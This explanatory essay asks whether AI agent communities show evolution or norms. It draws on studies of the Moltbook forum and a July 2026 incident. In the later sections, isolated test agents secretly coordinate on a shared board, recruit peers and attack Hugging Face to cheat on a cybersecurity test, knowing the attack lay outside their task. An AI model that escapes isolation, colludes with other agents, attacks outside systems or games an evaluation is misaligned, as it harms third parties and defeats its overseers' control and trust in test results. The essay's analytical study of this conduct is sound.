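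Feng and colleagues also looked for norms. In 130 of the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, an AI judge found at least one recurring pattern that it classed as a norm. Recurring patterns can have simpler causes, such as a shared topic or template. Posts in the format of a single token-trading scheme made up 57% of all posts in the data, and 96% of new posts on one day in February. Agents in other communities discussed the flood of trading posts, and about a third of the 886 distinct posts on the subject complained about it.

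This was copying on a huge scale, but it is unclear whether anyone was imitating success. The posts could have come from agents that saw others profit, from owners who told their agents to trade, or from a few people running scripts. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know who controlled each agent and whether the format spread faster after its users visibly gained something.

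Apparent enforcement is similarly difficult to interpret. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that potentially risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw replies upholding norms, and suggests that agents were beginning to regulate one another. But developers train language models to warn people about risky instructions, so each agent might have replied this way on its first day on the forum. A norm that formed there should strengthen over time, or differ between communities whose agents run on the same language model.

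### The people behind the agents

Human involvement makes all of this harder to interpret. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found the forum's database unprotected and reported that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents it claimed. People could also post directly as any agent. In Li's own data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments before the forum intervened. Li also examined six viral episodes, including a supposed new religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

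Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted without human prompting. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while human prompts at odd moments make the intervals irregular. Li measured this irregularity as the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous.

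The first figure is probably too low. If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts each time with probability *s*, its expected score is

$$\sqrt{1-s}$$

An agent that posts at one wake-up in ten scores about 0.95 without any human help. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups. Skipping posts at a constant rate can't raise the long-run score above 1, but Ning Li acknowledges that technical faults or changes in how often the agent finds something to say can. A 44-hour shutdown provides some independent support for the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward, and 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall.

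Evolution could still occur on Moltbook despite human influence, because owners may copy prompts that get attention. The relevant population would then be closer to the 17,000 owners than to the 1.5 million agents, and anyone who sees only the posts would miss most of what owners copy. Upvotes don't create new agents or remove unpopular ones. The lack of adaptation that Li and colleagues found is therefore evidence about how agents behave on a forum, not about which agents become common.

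### A shared effort among isolated agents

Agents behaved very differently when they met in a July 2026 incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to take a cybersecurity test, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

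The figure of 700 out of 1,200 understates how readily agents joined, because many of the 1,200 were not active when the attack began. Of the 533 that were active and had already spent at least four hours on the board, over 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task. They joined mainly because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test and were generally inclined to help their peers.

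The group was also organised. One agent sent roughly 10% of all work assignments while it was active, and others passed its assignments on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. The agents developed conventions for claiming a shared resource or telling others to stop, but these sometimes failed and conflicts broke out.

An evolutionary model with random encounters would leave out most of this. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task, so the members were not a random sample. They also didn't meet in pairs. An idea that passes from one agent to another, doubling the number who know it each round, needs about ten rounds to reach 1,200 agents, while a message on a board can reach all of them at once. A model in which every player chooses between the same two actions also cannot represent a coordinator, whose influence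 depends on others accepting its assignments.

Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group. This resembles contributing at a personal loss in a public goods game, but the agents often had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and some volunteers believed the test would disqualify them anyway. Their sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence of altruism than they would be if the agents had more to lose. A payoff table that assumed every agent had the same amount to lose would misrepresent them.

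The agents' decisions were also not independent. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that one internal OpenAI language model was the main one involved, while another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. When hundreds of copies of one model read the same board and make the same choice, the result is strong evidence of how that model behaves in that situation, but much weaker evidence of how often a mixed population would do the same.

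The incident can't test an evolutionary model of which agents become common, because joining the attack didn't lead to more copies of an agent. Text did spread, since agents copied tools and one handed its notes to a successor, but the record doesn't show whether the most useful text spread fastest. The group never reached a resting point. Many agents' runs ended at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. OpenAI has said that agents had used similar boards during training since May, so training may have encouraged the behaviour, but METR's investigation did not cover this.

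Even as a test of behaviour within a game, this is a single case, and people investigated it because it went badly wrong. Nobody varied the group's size, the rewards or the mix of language models. Groups that formed a board and did nothing remarkable would have attracted less attention, so to estimate how often such groups form, researchers would need to search the records of many comparable runs, including those in which the agents never found one another.
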